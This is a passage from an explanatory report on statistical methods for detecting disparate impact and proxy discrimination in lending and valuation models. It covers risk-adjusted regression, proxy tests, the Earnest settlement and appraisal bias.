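FDIC examiners still compare similar applicants, and the agency has expanded its guidance on redlining, steering and discriminatory marketing, according to FindKnowDo's *FDIC Removes Disparate Impact from Fair Lending Reviews*. Comparing applicants can expose a loan officer who excuses flaws only for white applicants. It is much less useful against an automated model without a race input, because the model treats identical files the same way. An examiner could still find unequal treatment in the steps that people control, such as manual exceptions to the model's decisions.

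### When a control hides the proxy

Munnell and colleagues acknowledged that their equation described what lenders actually considered, not what they ought to consider. That is appropriate for disparate treatment, where the question is whether race affected the decision beyond the lender's stated criteria. In a disparate impact case, the criteria themselves are in dispute, and controlling for all of them assumes that they are legitimate.

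An analyst choosing control variables can make two opposite mistakes. Omitted-variable bias arises when the regression leaves out a relevant factor that differs by race. If Black applicants have more debt and the analyst has no data on debt, the race coefficient will include its effect and may suggest discrimination where there is none. Included-variable bias arises when the analyst controls for a factor that is itself a proxy for race, so the race coefficient excludes the harm that the proxy causes. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) credits the second term to the legal scholar Ian Ayres, who illustrated it with Duke Power's diploma requirement in *Griggs*. Controlling for diplomas would have reduced the estimated racial gap in hiring, even though the workers were complaining that the diploma requirement excluded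 them for no good reason.

*Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, a later paper by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, presents a simple model of this case. Only workers with diplomas can be promoted, and their chances rise with experience, which has the same distribution in both races. If 70 per cent of white workers and 30 per cent of Black workers have diplomas, and half of the diploma-holders are promoted, the promotion rates are 35 and 15 per cent. A regression that controls for experience alone gives the full gap of 20 points. Adding diplomas as a control reduces the race coefficient to zero, although the company's policy has not changed.

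The same thing can happen with location. Suppose a lender divides a city into two zones and approves 80 per cent of applicants in zone A and 50 per cent in zone B, whatever their race.

| | White applicants | White approvals | Black applicants | Black approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone A | 800 | 640 (80%) | 200 | 160 (80%) |
| Zone B | 200 | 100 (50%) | 800 | 400 (50%) |
| Both zones | 1,000 | 740 (74%) | 1,000 | 560 (56%) |

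The raw gap is 18 percentage points. A regression with zone as a control compares white and Black applicants within each zone, where their approval rates are equal, so the gap disappears. If applicants in both zones are equally likely to repay, the lender has no reason to treat zone B more harshly, and the control has hidden the proxy. Similarly, Jung and colleagues argue that an analysis of historical redlining that controlled for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, because lenders used neighbourhood to discriminate.

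A similar pattern appeared in the Boston data on mortgage insurers, which cover part of a lender's loss if a borrower defaults. Race seemed to influence whether insurers refused an applicant, but the effect disappeared when Munnell and colleagues controlled for the racial composition of the neighbourhood. Insurers may have been avoiding minority neighbourhoods while treating applicants within them alike, regardless of race. The evidence is weak because insurers refused very few applicants. Minority neighbourhoods may also have differed in other ways that mattered to insurers.

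For the lenders' own decisions, adding a separate control for each of more than 500 census tracts had the opposite effect and increased the race coefficient, so controlling for location can move the coefficient either way. White applicants, too, were refused more often when buying in minority areas (16 per cent) than in mostly white areas (10 per cent). Without the tract controls, those refusals raised the white refusal rate and hid part of the racial difference between applicants in the same area.

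Leaving location out altogether is also unsafe, because if zone B has a greater flood risk, the raw gap will include a difference that the lender can justify. Ayres proposed keeping such a variable in the regression but limiting its coefficient to what the analyst can justify. Suppose flood risk warrants an approval rate 10 points lower in zone B, but the lender's rate is 30 points lower. A justified policy would approve 80 per cent of applicants in zone A and 70 per cent in zone B, or 78 per cent of white applicants and 72 per cent of Black applicants. The justified gap is therefore 6 points, and flood risk does not account for the other 12. Jung and colleagues note that the limit on the coefficient is hard to choose and defend.

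### Controlling for risk alone

Jung and colleagues' alternative, risk-adjusted regression, does not require the analyst to approve or reject each control. It compares applicants who pose the same risk, however they came to pose it. For a lender, the method has three steps:

1. Use the records of past borrowers to estimate each applicant's probability of default from all available information, including race and possible proxies.
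2. Run a regression of the lender's decisions on race and this estimated risk, with no other controls.
3. Calculate how much the result could change if an unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the chance of default.

The equation for the second step is:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = cR + g(risk)

The function g allows approval to fall gradually as risk rises or to drop sharply at a cut-off. In the zone example, if everyone is equally likely to repay, everyone has the same estimated risk, so controlling for risk leaves the 18-point gap unchanged. A proxy can affect the comparison only to the extent that it predicts default.

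The first step includes race because a model without it can estimate a group's risk incorrectly, which would distort the comparison. A lender could not lawfully use race this way to make decisions, but the tester's estimates do not affect anyone's loan.

Jung and colleagues tried the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. The decision was whether to frisk someone, and the risk was the chance that the person had a weapon. Officers frisked 44 per cent of the white people they stopped, 57 per cent of Black people and 58 per cent of Hispanic people. The table shows the odds of being frisked for Black and Hispanic people relative to white people.

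| Controls | Black and Hispanic pedestrians' odds of a frisk |
|---|---|
| None | About 1.7 times |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 times |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 2 times |

The regression with every control controlled for factors such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but barely predicted weapons. The risk-adjusted disparity was larger than even the raw disparity because stopped white pedestrians were more likely to have weapons (2.7 per cent) than stopped Black (1.5 per cent) or Hispanic (1.7 per cent) pedestrians. The disparity persisted when the team allowed for an unrecorded factor that tripled the odds of both a frisk and finding a weapon.

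The method suited the police data because a frisk has a clear purpose and its outcome is easy to record. It is harder to apply to lending because it evaluates every decision against the target variable, and recorded defaults may themselves result from discrimination, a form of label bias. If they do, the method will count the effects of that discrimination as legitimate risk. Suppose a lender has charged zone B borrowers higher interest for the same risk, and the larger payments have pushed some of them into default. The first step will then rate zone B as riskier, and the second will treat its lower approval rate as justified.

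The data also show repayment only for people who received loans. The method assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded information. This may be false if loan officers relied on impressions they did not write down. An automated model uses only recorded information, but if it refuses everyone below its cut-off, the tester has no repayment records for similar applicants and must extrapolate from those approved.

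Risk-adjusted regression also works only if some applicants of different races and from different areas pose similar risks. Suppose every applicant in zone B had a 6 per cent risk of default and every applicant in zone A a 5 per cent risk. Controlling for risk would then amount to controlling for zone. The adjusted gap would vanish, even though a one-point difference in risk hardly justifies a 30-point difference in approvals. Real applicants vary more, but a tester should check how far the groups' risks overlap before relying on the result.

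The later paper by Jung and colleagues replaces the third step with a test of how much errors in the risk estimates could change the disparity. The tester chooses a plausible average error and calculates the largest and smallest disparities consistent with it. If even the smallest is well above zero, an opponent has to argue that the risk estimates are less accurate than the tester assumed.

### Comparing how approved borrowers repay

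An outcome test looks at what happened after the decision. The economist Gary Becker proposed it, reasoning that a group that a lender holds to a stricter standard should default less often. HUD later used the same reasoning in its 2020 defence for predictive models, which it abandoned. In a 1993 magazine column, Becker argued that the evidence against banks did not prove bias. The complaint that the Boston study had ignored foreclosures relied on similar reasoning.

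The test is attractive because it needs only borrowers' race and repayment records, not a list of controls. But it has the same flaw as HUD's defence, a problem economists call inframarginality. A default rate is an average over all approved borrowers, so it doesn't show how often those at the cut-off default. This can hide discrimination, as the earlier table on that defence showed.

Comparing repayment rates can also make a lender that applies the same standard to everyone appear to discriminate. Jung and colleagues imagine white applicants who have either a 95 or a 50 per cent chance of repaying, and Black applicants who have either a 99 or a 50 per cent chance. If a lender approves everyone with at least a 90 per cent chance, its white borrowers repay 95 per cent of the time and its Black borrowers 99 per cent, which makes the standard for Black applicants look stricter.

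Comparing profits can reduce the problem when lenders charge riskier borrowers higher interest rates. If the lender prices risk accurately, loans to each group should earn similar returns even if one group defaults more often. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 79,251 personal loans that an online lending platform made in 2019 without human intervention. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 per cent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3 per cent and loans to women 9.1 per cent.

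By this standard, the platform undercharged Black borrowers and men for their risk and overcharged women. The lender had not planned this, since its target returns for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues looked for the cause by training their own model on the same inputs. Without race or gender, the model underestimated Black borrowers' defaults and slightly overestimated women's. Adding race and gender, which lending law forbids, corrected these errors but would also have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points.

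The result may not hold for mortgages or for other lenders, and the study had to rely on the platform's BISG estimates of borrowers' race. The test also covers only prices, so a lender that refused Black applicants at random and charged the rest fairly would pass. But the study shows that a race-blind model can misprice loans in either direction, so a tester should not assume that the model's errors always harm the group with the lower approval rate.

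### Which inputs count as legitimate

An analyst studying a loan officer's decisions has to guess what the officer considered, and critics can always suggest another omitted variable. The developer of a learned model has a complete list of its inputs and can rerun it on any file. But a regression that controls for all the inputs of a race-blind model is bound to find no effect of race, so the dispute shifts from whether race mattered to which inputs may count as legitimate.

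Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that a company's use of a model helps plaintiffs, because the company has to explain why it needs those particular inputs and weights, while a manager can defend a decision as an overall judgement. They accept that plaintiffs can rarely see the model, and blame the shortage of successful cases on this. Their argument is persuasive about identifying the practice and measuring its effects, but rerunning a model cannot settle whether a lender should be allowed to use a credit score.

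The law only partly settles which factors are legitimate. According to Coots and colleagues, creditworthiness is the only business aim that courts have accepted as a justification for disparities in lending, and courts have rejected "market forces" as an excuse for charging some groups more. An input that predicts how much a borrower is willing to pay is therefore hard to defend, even if it increases profits. By contrast, Kumar and colleagues reported in 2022 that no disparate impact challenge to credit scores had succeeded, partly because regulators took a broad view of what counts as related to creditworthiness.

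Because the choice of controls can decide the result, a tester should report the gap under more than one set of controls. In the zone example, the report would give a gap of 18 points with no controls and zero after controlling for zone, then present the evidence on whether people in zone B repay less often. For a real model, the tester would start with factors that both sides accept, such as income and existing debt, then add the disputed inputs one at a time. If adding postcode sharply reduces the gap, the tester should test more closely whether postcode predicts repayment or mainly serves as a proxy for race.

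## Finding proxies inside a learned model

Suppose adding postcode to a regression closes most of the racial gap in approvals. Postcode may be standing in for race, or people in some postcodes may repay less often regardless of race. To tell these explanations apart, a tester has to measure both proxy capacity and proxy use. Proxy capacity is how well a variable, or a set of variables, reveals a protected characteristic. Proxy use is how much a model's output depends on a variable because that variable reveals the protected characteristic.

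A variable can have proxy capacity without any proxy use. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of face photographs. An algorithm could probably predict skin colour from them accurately, but a model trained on them for another task does not necessarily rely on skin colour. Capacity depends only on the data, so a tester can measure it before anyone builds a model. Measuring use requires access to the model and a way to work out why a variable helps it predict.

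### The CHEZ case

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a district as a proxy for ethnicity in *CHEZ* (2015). CHEZ, a Bulgarian electricity company, usually mounted meters about 1.7 metres above the ground. In a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, it mounted them at six to seven metres, where residents could not easily read them. The company said people there had tampered with meters and taken electricity illegally. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, complained of ethnic discrimination.

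Living in the district was a strong but imperfect sign of being Roma. Nikolova, for example, was not Roma. The height of the meters plainly depended on the district, but the parties disagreed about whether this was because of the residents' ethnicity or because of tampering. The Court left that question to the Bulgarian judges but told them to consider that the company had blamed the tampering mainly on Roma people, had offered no evidence of the tampering, and had for years treated all residents alike, whether or not they had tampered. The Court also held that Nikolova could complain because she had suffered the same treatment as the Roma residents.

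A tester could replace the district with a direct measure of tampering. If the company had raised meters wherever recorded tampering passed a certain rate, adding the district back would not improve a prediction of meter height. If it did improve the prediction, the company would have to explain why.

Weerts and colleagues class *CHEZ* with cases about the decision-maker's reasons. They focus on another kind of direct discrimination in European law, in which a criterion is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. A claimant who proves such a link, and shows that the criterion significantly influenced the outcome, usually wins without the defendant being allowed to justify it. British courts require the criterion to correspond exactly to the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was 60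 for women and 65 for men, so only men paid because of the difference.

Few variables in a housing model would meet that standard, since almost every postcode has residents of more than one race. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the European court held that even country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. American law has no equivalent rule, so a tester there measures capacity and use as evidence for the claims described earlier.

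### Correlation and mutual information

The simplest measure of capacity is the correlation between a variable X and group membership Z, where Z is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else:

r = Cov(X, Z) ÷ (SD(X) × SD(Z))

The correlation lies between −1 and 1, and zero means the two variables have no straight-line relationship. Correlation works well for a variable such as neighbourhood income if the Black share of applicants falls steadily as income rises. It does not work for raw postcodes, which have no meaningful order, and it can miss a group concentrated in the middle of a range.

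Mutual information does not require an order or a straight line. It measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Z:

I(X; Z) = the sum of P(x, z) × log[P(x, z) ÷ (P(x) × P(z))] over all combinations of values

If X and Z are unrelated, P(x, z) equals P(x) × P(z) for every combination, so each logarithm is zero and the total is zero.

Weerts and colleagues tried this measure on the Adult dataset, which holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. The variable most informative about sex was each person's relationship to the householder, which scored only 0.271 on a scale where 1 means that two variables are interchangeable. The counts show that this low score is misleading.

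| Relationship to householder | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 19,715 | 1 |
| Wife | 3 | 2,328 |
| Not in family | 6,713 | 5,870 |
| Own child | 4,205 | 3,376 |
| Unmarried | 1,197 | 3,928 |
| Other relative | 817 | 689 |

The values "husband" and "wife" reveal sex almost perfectly, and they cover 45 per cent of the people in the data. The variable's score is low because it averages in the other four categories, which reveal much less. A reviewer who investigated only variables with scores above 0.5 would not have investigated this variable. Counting the members of each group at each value avoids this mistake, but a reviewer with thousands of variables needs a rule to decide which counts matter.

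### The distributional proxy test

Sharma proposed such a rule. The distributional proxy test judges a variable by its most revealing value instead of its average. It has three steps:

1. Divide the variable into regions, such as the separate values of a category or ten equal-sized bands of a number.
2. Calculate the protected group's share of the people in each region.
3. Flag the variable if the highest share reaches the threshold T.

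The threshold is:

T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B, known as a Bayes factor, is the number by which being in the region must multiply the odds that a person belongs to the group. If the group makes up 12 per cent of applicants, those odds start at 12 to 88, or 0.136. Multiplying them by a B of 19 gives odds of 2.59, which means the group makes up 72 per cent of applicants in the region.

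| Group's share of all applicants | Share that triggers a flag when B = 19 | B that a fixed 95 per cent threshold would require |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 19 |
| 12% | 72% | 139 |
| 3% | 37% | 614 |

The last column shows why Sharma varies the threshold. If a variable had to identify a group with 95 per cent certainty, proxies for small groups would almost never qualify.

Sharma first tested the method on 10,000 artificial records in which the group made up 20 per cent of people, so the threshold was 0.83. One variable had a pocket in the middle of its range, covering a tenth of the records, where 91 per cent of people belonged to the group. The test's estimate for that pocket was 0.86, high enough to flag it, although the variable's correlation with group membership was only 0.02. A second variable had an equally revealing value that applied to 1 per cent of people. Its estimate was 0.85,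 although its mutual information was only 0.01. However, variables built to sit exactly at the threshold had average estimates between 0.74 and 0.81, so the test tends to miss borderline cases.

On the Adult data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" for women. It also flagged work in private households for women (94 per cent of these workers were female), birth in Jamaica or Haiti for Black people, and birth in several Asian countries for Asian people. Mutual information had ranked birth in the United States as more revealing of Asian identity than birth in China, because many more people were born in the United States.

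The test can flag a value even when most people with that value are outside the group. It flagged birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for a recorded race of "other", although only 20 per cent of the 103 people born there were in that group. The group made up 0.8 per cent of the data, so people born there were far more likely than average to belong to it.

The result depends heavily on B, which the lender chooses. In a test on Californian census data, Sharma set B at 3 and flagged educational attainment, because 29 per cent of people without a high-school diploma belonged to the "some other race" category, just above the threshold of 28 per cent. With B at 19, the same variable would pass easily. Sharma suggests using variables that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. This makes the standard consistent within a company, but a plaintiff who objects to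 credit scores would not accept that standard.

Using estimated race makes the shares too low. Suppose an estimator gives members of a group an average probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. A region where 95 per cent of people belong to the group will appear to have a share of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so the tester has to lower a threshold of 0.95 to 0.86. This correction fails when the tester uses BISG to examine a postcode, because BISG already uses the address to estimate race.

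The test measures only capacity, so it can also pass a variable that a model uses purely as a proxy. In the earlier eviction example, one postcode was 80 per cent Black and the other 20 per cent, and postcode predicted evictions only by indicating race. If the two postcodes have equal populations, the threshold at B = 19 is 95 per cent and postcode passes.

Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods, including a way to adjust flagged variables instead of removing them. The experiments used artificial and census data, so they do not show how many variables the test would flag in a real lending model. The formula is easy to check, but an outside tester should choose B independently of the lender.

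### Predicting race from all the inputs

A review that examines variables separately can miss a proxy made of many weak signals. In the earlier application form example, each of the ten answers has a Bayes factor of 1.5, far below 19, but their combined Bayes factor is 58.

Two variables can also reveal a protected characteristic together when neither does alone. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Once the school has many female graduates, attendance is a weak predictor of a person's sex, and so is age. Together, they identify the graduates who must be men because they attended before the school admitted girls.

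To find such combinations, a tester trains a second model to predict the protected characteristic from everything the first model sees:

1. Take the inputs exactly as the lending model receives them, and add reported race for a sample of applicants.
2. Train a model to predict race from those inputs. Weerts and colleagues advise using the same type of model as the lender, so that it can find the same kinds of pattern.
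3. Measure its accuracy on applicants it has not seen.

The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen member of the group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

Ceccon and colleagues calculated this figure as 0.93 for sex in the Adult data and 0.98 for race in data on crime in American communities, but only 0.68 for race in a more recent set of census records. The strength of the proxies mattered when the researchers falsified outcomes. In the Adult data, they relabelled a fifth of the high-income women in the training records as low-income. The trained model then missed many more high-income women, and the gap between high-income men's and women's chances of being correctly identified grew from 8 to 21 percentage points. The same change to the recent census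 records, which had weaker proxies, left the racial gap at 5 points.

A tester can therefore use joint prediction to gauge how much damage biased outcomes could do, but not whether any has occurred, because a model may not use race-revealing inputs as proxies for race. No regulator or court has set a maximum AUC. A high AUC is hard to avoid in lending if creditworthiness differs between racial groups, because accurate measures of creditworthiness will then help predict race.

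A low AUC does not rule out a proxy either. In Sharma's experiments, the value that applied to 1 per cent of people gave an AUC of only 0.51, although nearly everyone who had it belonged to the group. A tester should therefore combine joint prediction with a search for individual values that reveal group membership.

### The input accountability test

The remaining methods are meant to separate a variable's legitimate predictive power from the part that comes from race. Robert Bartlett, a legal scholar, and his co-authors proposed the input accountability test, in which the tester removes the part of a variable that is related to a legitimate factor and checks whether the rest still correlates with race. Kumar and colleagues quote the Bartlett group's conclusion that a lender may not use a variable with "significant residual correlation with race or ethnicity".

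The test uses two steps. First, fit a regression of the contested variable X on the legitimate factor W:

X = a + bW + e

The remainder e is the part of X that W does not explain. If e differs by race, the variable fails the test.

Height requirements for prison guards, as in *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, are a simple example of a proxy. Suppose the job requires strength. Taller people tend to be stronger, but men also tend to be taller than women of the same strength. The part of height that strength does not explain therefore differs by sex, which makes height a proxy for sex. The employer could measure strength instead.

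Suppose a lender has a postcode index, X, and a job security score, W. White applicants score one point higher on job security, on average, than Black applicants, and in the regression the index rises by two points for each point of job security. Job security can therefore account for a two-point racial gap in the index. If the actual gap is five points, the other three remain in the residual, e, and the lender has to defend that difference or drop the index.

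This test detects a variable that predicts something useful but also reveals a lot about race. It examines one variable at a time, so it can pass ten variables that each weakly predict race but together identify it. In a very large sample, it can also fail a variable for a trivial correlation with race unless the tester sets a minimum correlation.

Finding W is harder because nobody can observe creditworthiness directly. Recorded defaults are a poor substitute, since default is a yes-or-no event that depends partly on luck and even a perfect measure of risk predicts it only loosely. A regression of that perfect measure on defaults would explain little of its variation, and the large unexplained part would differ by race wherever risk did, so the measure would fail the test. The test's results are only as reliable as the measure of the legitimate factor, and choosing that factor raises the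 same dispute as choosing controls in a regression.

### Pope and Sydnor's method

The Federal Reserve used a more lenient test in a 2007 study of credit scores. According to Kumar and colleagues, it treated a credit characteristic as a proxy only if its predictive power came solely from its link with demographics. Such a characteristic would not predict repayment among people of the same race. The study found that credit characteristics still predicted repayment within racial groups and concluded that they did not cause a disparate impact.

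This definition is too narrow for most models, because a variable passes if it has any predictive power of its own, however much of its weight comes from race. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, offer a way to measure the two parts. Their method uses the equation introduced earlier:

Y = a + bX + cR + error

Suppose the outcome Y is default, X is a postcode index and R is group membership. The calculation has three steps:

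1. Fit the equation with race included. Default risk rises by 0.10 for each unit of the index among people of the same race (b), and by 0.06 with membership of the group (c).
2. Fit it again without race. Membership of the group rises by 0.8 for each unit of the index, so the index absorbs part of the effect of race. Its coefficient becomes 0.10 + 0.06 × 0.8, or 0.148.
3. Subtract the first coefficient from the second. The difference, 0.048, is the part of the index that stands in for race, and it makes up about a third of the race-blind coefficient.

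Under the Federal Reserve's definition, this index would not be a proxy, because 0.10 of its effect remains among people of the same race. The postcode in the eviction example would be a proxy because its b was zero.

Pope and Sydnor also make predictions using the coefficients from the first step, but give everyone the same value for race, the group's share of the whole population. Two applicants one unit apart on the index then differ by 10 percentage points in predicted risk, instead of 14.8. This method keeps any information postcode provides about risk among people of the same race, which a model without postcode would lose.

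Like risk-adjusted regression, the method depends on the outcome data. If past discrimination caused some of the recorded defaults, its effect can appear in b as legitimate risk. The tester also needs reported race rather than BISG estimates, which already use the address.

Learned models rarely have a single coefficient for each input, but a similar comparison is possible. Lam (2024), in *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference*, trained a model on a national survey of mortgage borrowers with race included, then scored everyone as if they were white. Lam compared this approach with a race-blind model that left out 89 of 1,012 inputs because they correlated with being Black. The race-blind model was noticeably less accurate than one that used everyone's actual race. Scoring everyone as white recovered most of the lost accuracy.

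The approach needs people of different races with similar inputs. Lam gives the example of historically Black colleges, where white graduates are so rare that a model cannot learn how attendance affects their repayment. The most segregated postcodes pose the same problem. The method would not necessarily prevent disparate impact, although Lam suggests it would, because a variable that genuinely predicts default can still disproportionately exclude Black applicants. A court would still have to consider the lender's justification.

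Lam accepts that Regulation B may prohibit lenders from training such a model for lending decisions, because the regulation forbids them to consider race in any aspect of a credit transaction. A tester can use the same calculation without making lending decisions. Scoring the same applicants with the race-blind model and the corrected one shows whose scores change and by how much.

### Why importance scores can hide a proxy

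Lenders often use explanation software to rank a model's inputs by importance, and a reviewer may examine only the top-ranked ones. Kumar and colleagues describe a long-running dispute about what "importance" means. Some researchers judge an input by how much the output changes when the input changes. Others judge it by how much it improves the model, or by what it contributes when combined with each possible subset of the other inputs.

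These definitions give different answers when inputs overlap. Suppose the lender adds a neighbourhood income score that exactly duplicates the postcode index. The two together still have an effect of 0.148, but the data don't determine how the model should divide it between them.

| Measure of importance | Postcode index | Neighbourhood income score |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient in one possible model | 0.148 | 0 |
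| Coefficient in another model with identical predictions | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Accuracy lost by removing that input and refitting | None | None |
| Average contribution across all subsets, refitting each time | Half | Half |

Every row describes the same predictions for the same applicants. With ten near-copies instead of two, the last measure would assign each about a tenth of the total, and all ten could fall below a reviewer's cut-off. The version a developer gets may depend on the random starting point of training or on a setting that penalises complexity.

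The same problem affects a legal argument in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), which concerns employment models. Under that argument, a variable that adds no explanatory power has no "proxy power", even if it correlates strongly with sex. This is reasonable for a variable that is of no use to the model. But in the table, neither input adds explanatory power when the other is present, so applying the argument to each in turn would clear both and overlook the 0.048 that stands in for race.

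A tester can avoid this by grouping related inputs, such as everything derived from an address, and measuring the group's effect. This helps only if the tester knows which inputs belong together. A tester might not think to group a phone contract with a choice of bank, even if the two together reveal race.

### Searching for combinations inside the model

A search inside the model can find combinations of inputs that act as proxies without someone grouping the inputs in advance. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Anupam Datta and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use as an intermediate calculation in the model that is strongly associated with the protected characteristic and also influences the output. To measure influence, the tester replaces the result of that calculation for one person with the result for another person chosen at random, then records how often the decision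 changes.

This search takes too long on large models. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, devised a faster version for models that add up weighted inputs. They consider every component P that takes between none and all of each input's contribution:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … where each α lies between 0 and 1

Each β is the weight that the model gives an input. Two formulas then describe the component:

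Association = Cov(P, Z)² ÷ (Var(P) × Var(Z))

Influence = Var(P) ÷ Var(model output)

A component's association is the square of its correlation with the protected characteristic Z. Its influence is how much it varies relative to how much the final score varies. The tester sets a minimum for each, and an optimisation program searches for a component that exceeds both.

Suppose a model's score is the sum of ten equally weighted inputs that are uncorrelated with one another, and each has an association of 0.05 with race. Each input accounts for a tenth of the variation in the score. Together, they have an association of 0.50 and an influence of 1, so the search identifies their combination as a strong proxy, while a review of single inputs would find only ten weak ones.

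Yeom and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities. The single input most closely tied to race had an association of 0.73 with it, while a combination of 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34 on the model's predictions. The predictions were also more strongly associated with race (0.65) than the recorded crime in the training data was (0.48).

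They then examined a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting. They had no access to the model, so they built an imitation that explained about 80 per cent of the variation in its scores. The proxies for race were weak. Components with an association with race of at least 0.03 had an influence of no more than 0.11, and when the threshold was raised to 0.05, the influence fell almost to zero. Much of the remaining influence came from recorded gang membership.

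Yeom and colleagues let a tester exempt one variable with a good justification, and they suggested gang membership as a candidate. With it exempted, no remaining component had an association above 0.033. This exemption is justified only if the police recorded gang membership fairly. If they were quicker to label Black men as gang members than other men, exempting the variable would hide the proxy, just as a poorly chosen control would.

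The search can find proxies in a model whose average outcomes are equal. Suppose a developer discovers that a model overstates Black applicants' risk, then lowers a few of their risk scores until the group averages match. The original calculation still harms the other Black applicants. Comparing averages would miss this, but the search would detect the original calculation inside the adjusted model. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, the Supreme Court likewise held that an equal final result does not excuse a discriminatory step.

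Sometimes the components cancel out for everyone. In the crime model, one component varied 14.5 times as much as the final score because other inputs offset most of its variation. Yeom and colleagues count this as proxy use, but a tester should check whether the offset fails for some people before concluding that the component harms anyone.

The method also handles only models that add up weighted inputs, and most modern lending models are more complex. Nor does it account for why an input predicts the outcome. An accurate measure of debt could have a high association with race and a high influence on the model's output, and the tester would still need a method such as Pope and Sydnor's to estimate how much of its effect came from race.

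### Causal definitions

In 2017, Niki Kilbertus and colleagues defined proxy discrimination in terms of cause and effect. The tester draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A variable can be a proxy only if a path of arrows leads to it from the protected characteristic, and the model discriminates if changing that variable would change the model's output. Weerts and colleagues point out that this definition excludes some variables that predict the protected characteristic well. If ancestry determines both a person's race and their surname, for example, the surname can predict race very accurately without being an effect of it.

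The definition also covers indirect effects. Suppose a model gives no weight to postcode but a great deal to the value of an applicant's home. Moving the applicant to another postcode would change the home's value and therefore the score. Someone who altered only the postcode field would see no change in the score and might wrongly conclude that location did not matter.

A causal diagram consists mostly of assumptions that data on past applicants cannot confirm. One expert may draw an arrow from race to postcode because of steering and redlining, while another attributes the same pattern to income. Critics also object to treating race as something an analyst can change while holding everything else fixed. As Kumar and colleagues summarise this criticism, some of what a diagram shows as effects of race, such as where people live, may be part of what race means in a society. Causal diagrams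 are still useful for making each side state which paths it considers legitimate, but they do not provide an independent measurement.

### The Earnest settlement

On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations that addressed a contested variable (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025, *Disparate Impact Lives*).

Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans scored applicants partly on the Cohort Default Rate, a figure published by the US Department of Education that gives the average rate of loan defaults among people who attended a particular college. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms. Earnest denied the allegations.

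Using this variable, like using a postcode, means judging a person by the average record of a group. A graduate who has never missed a payment receives a lower score if former students of the same college have defaulted more often. Earnest's staff had chosen the variables and weights by hand, so a learning algorithm did not discover this proxy. The state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to copy past decisions on refinancing applications. A model trained to copy past decisions can reproduce the effect of a variable that is not among its inputs.

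The state alleged a disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and therefore a breach of Massachusetts consumer protection law. It did not call the default rate a proxy. The agreement omits the size of the disparity and whether the default rate predicted repayment among borrowers of the same race. Pope and Sydnor's method would have required evidence on the second point. The state relied instead on the harm to Black and Hispanic applicants and on Earnest's failure to test its models or set firm procedures for judging whether a variable predicted default.

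Earnest agreed not to use the default rate or a college's rank in any current or future model. Other inputs, such as the name of the college combined with the type of degree, could carry much of the same information. The agreement partly addresses this by requiring Earnest to test its underwriting models every year and after events such as a model update. It does not specify a statistical test, so Earnest could meet the requirement by comparing outcomes without looking for a proxy made of several inputs.

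## Testing appraisals and automated home valuations

A tester who checks a model's predictions against recorded outcomes has to assume that the record is sound, which is hard to defend for home values. An automated valuation model (AVM) learns mainly from past sales. If buyers pay less for homes in Black neighbourhoods because of who lives there, the sale prices reflect that prejudice, and a model that predicts them perfectly will repeat it. This is label bias, which can also affect recorded defaults. Human appraisers have the same problem because they also start from past sales.

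### How an appraiser reaches a value

A lender orders an appraisal to check that a home is worth enough to secure the loan. For most houses, the appraiser works in three steps:

1. Choose at least three recent sales of similar homes nearby, known as comparables.
2. Adjust each price for differences from the home in question. If a comparable sold for $262,000 and has a second bathroom worth $7,000 that the home lacks, its adjusted price is $255,000.
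3. Weigh the adjusted prices and settle on one figure.

Race can affect the choice of comparables through the area the appraiser searches. Suppose a house stands at the edge of a mostly Black neighbourhood where similar houses sell for about $255,000, and similar houses in a mostly white neighbourhood a few streets away sell for about $300,000. The appraised value depends largely on where the appraiser draws the boundary of the search area. Adjustments for condition and location leave room for judgement too. The appraiser also describes the neighbourhood, including whether prices there are rising, stable or falling. The federal underwriting manual of the 1930s advised appraisers to consider residents' race. They can no longer lawfully do so, but a narrow boundary or a pessimistic description can have the same effect.

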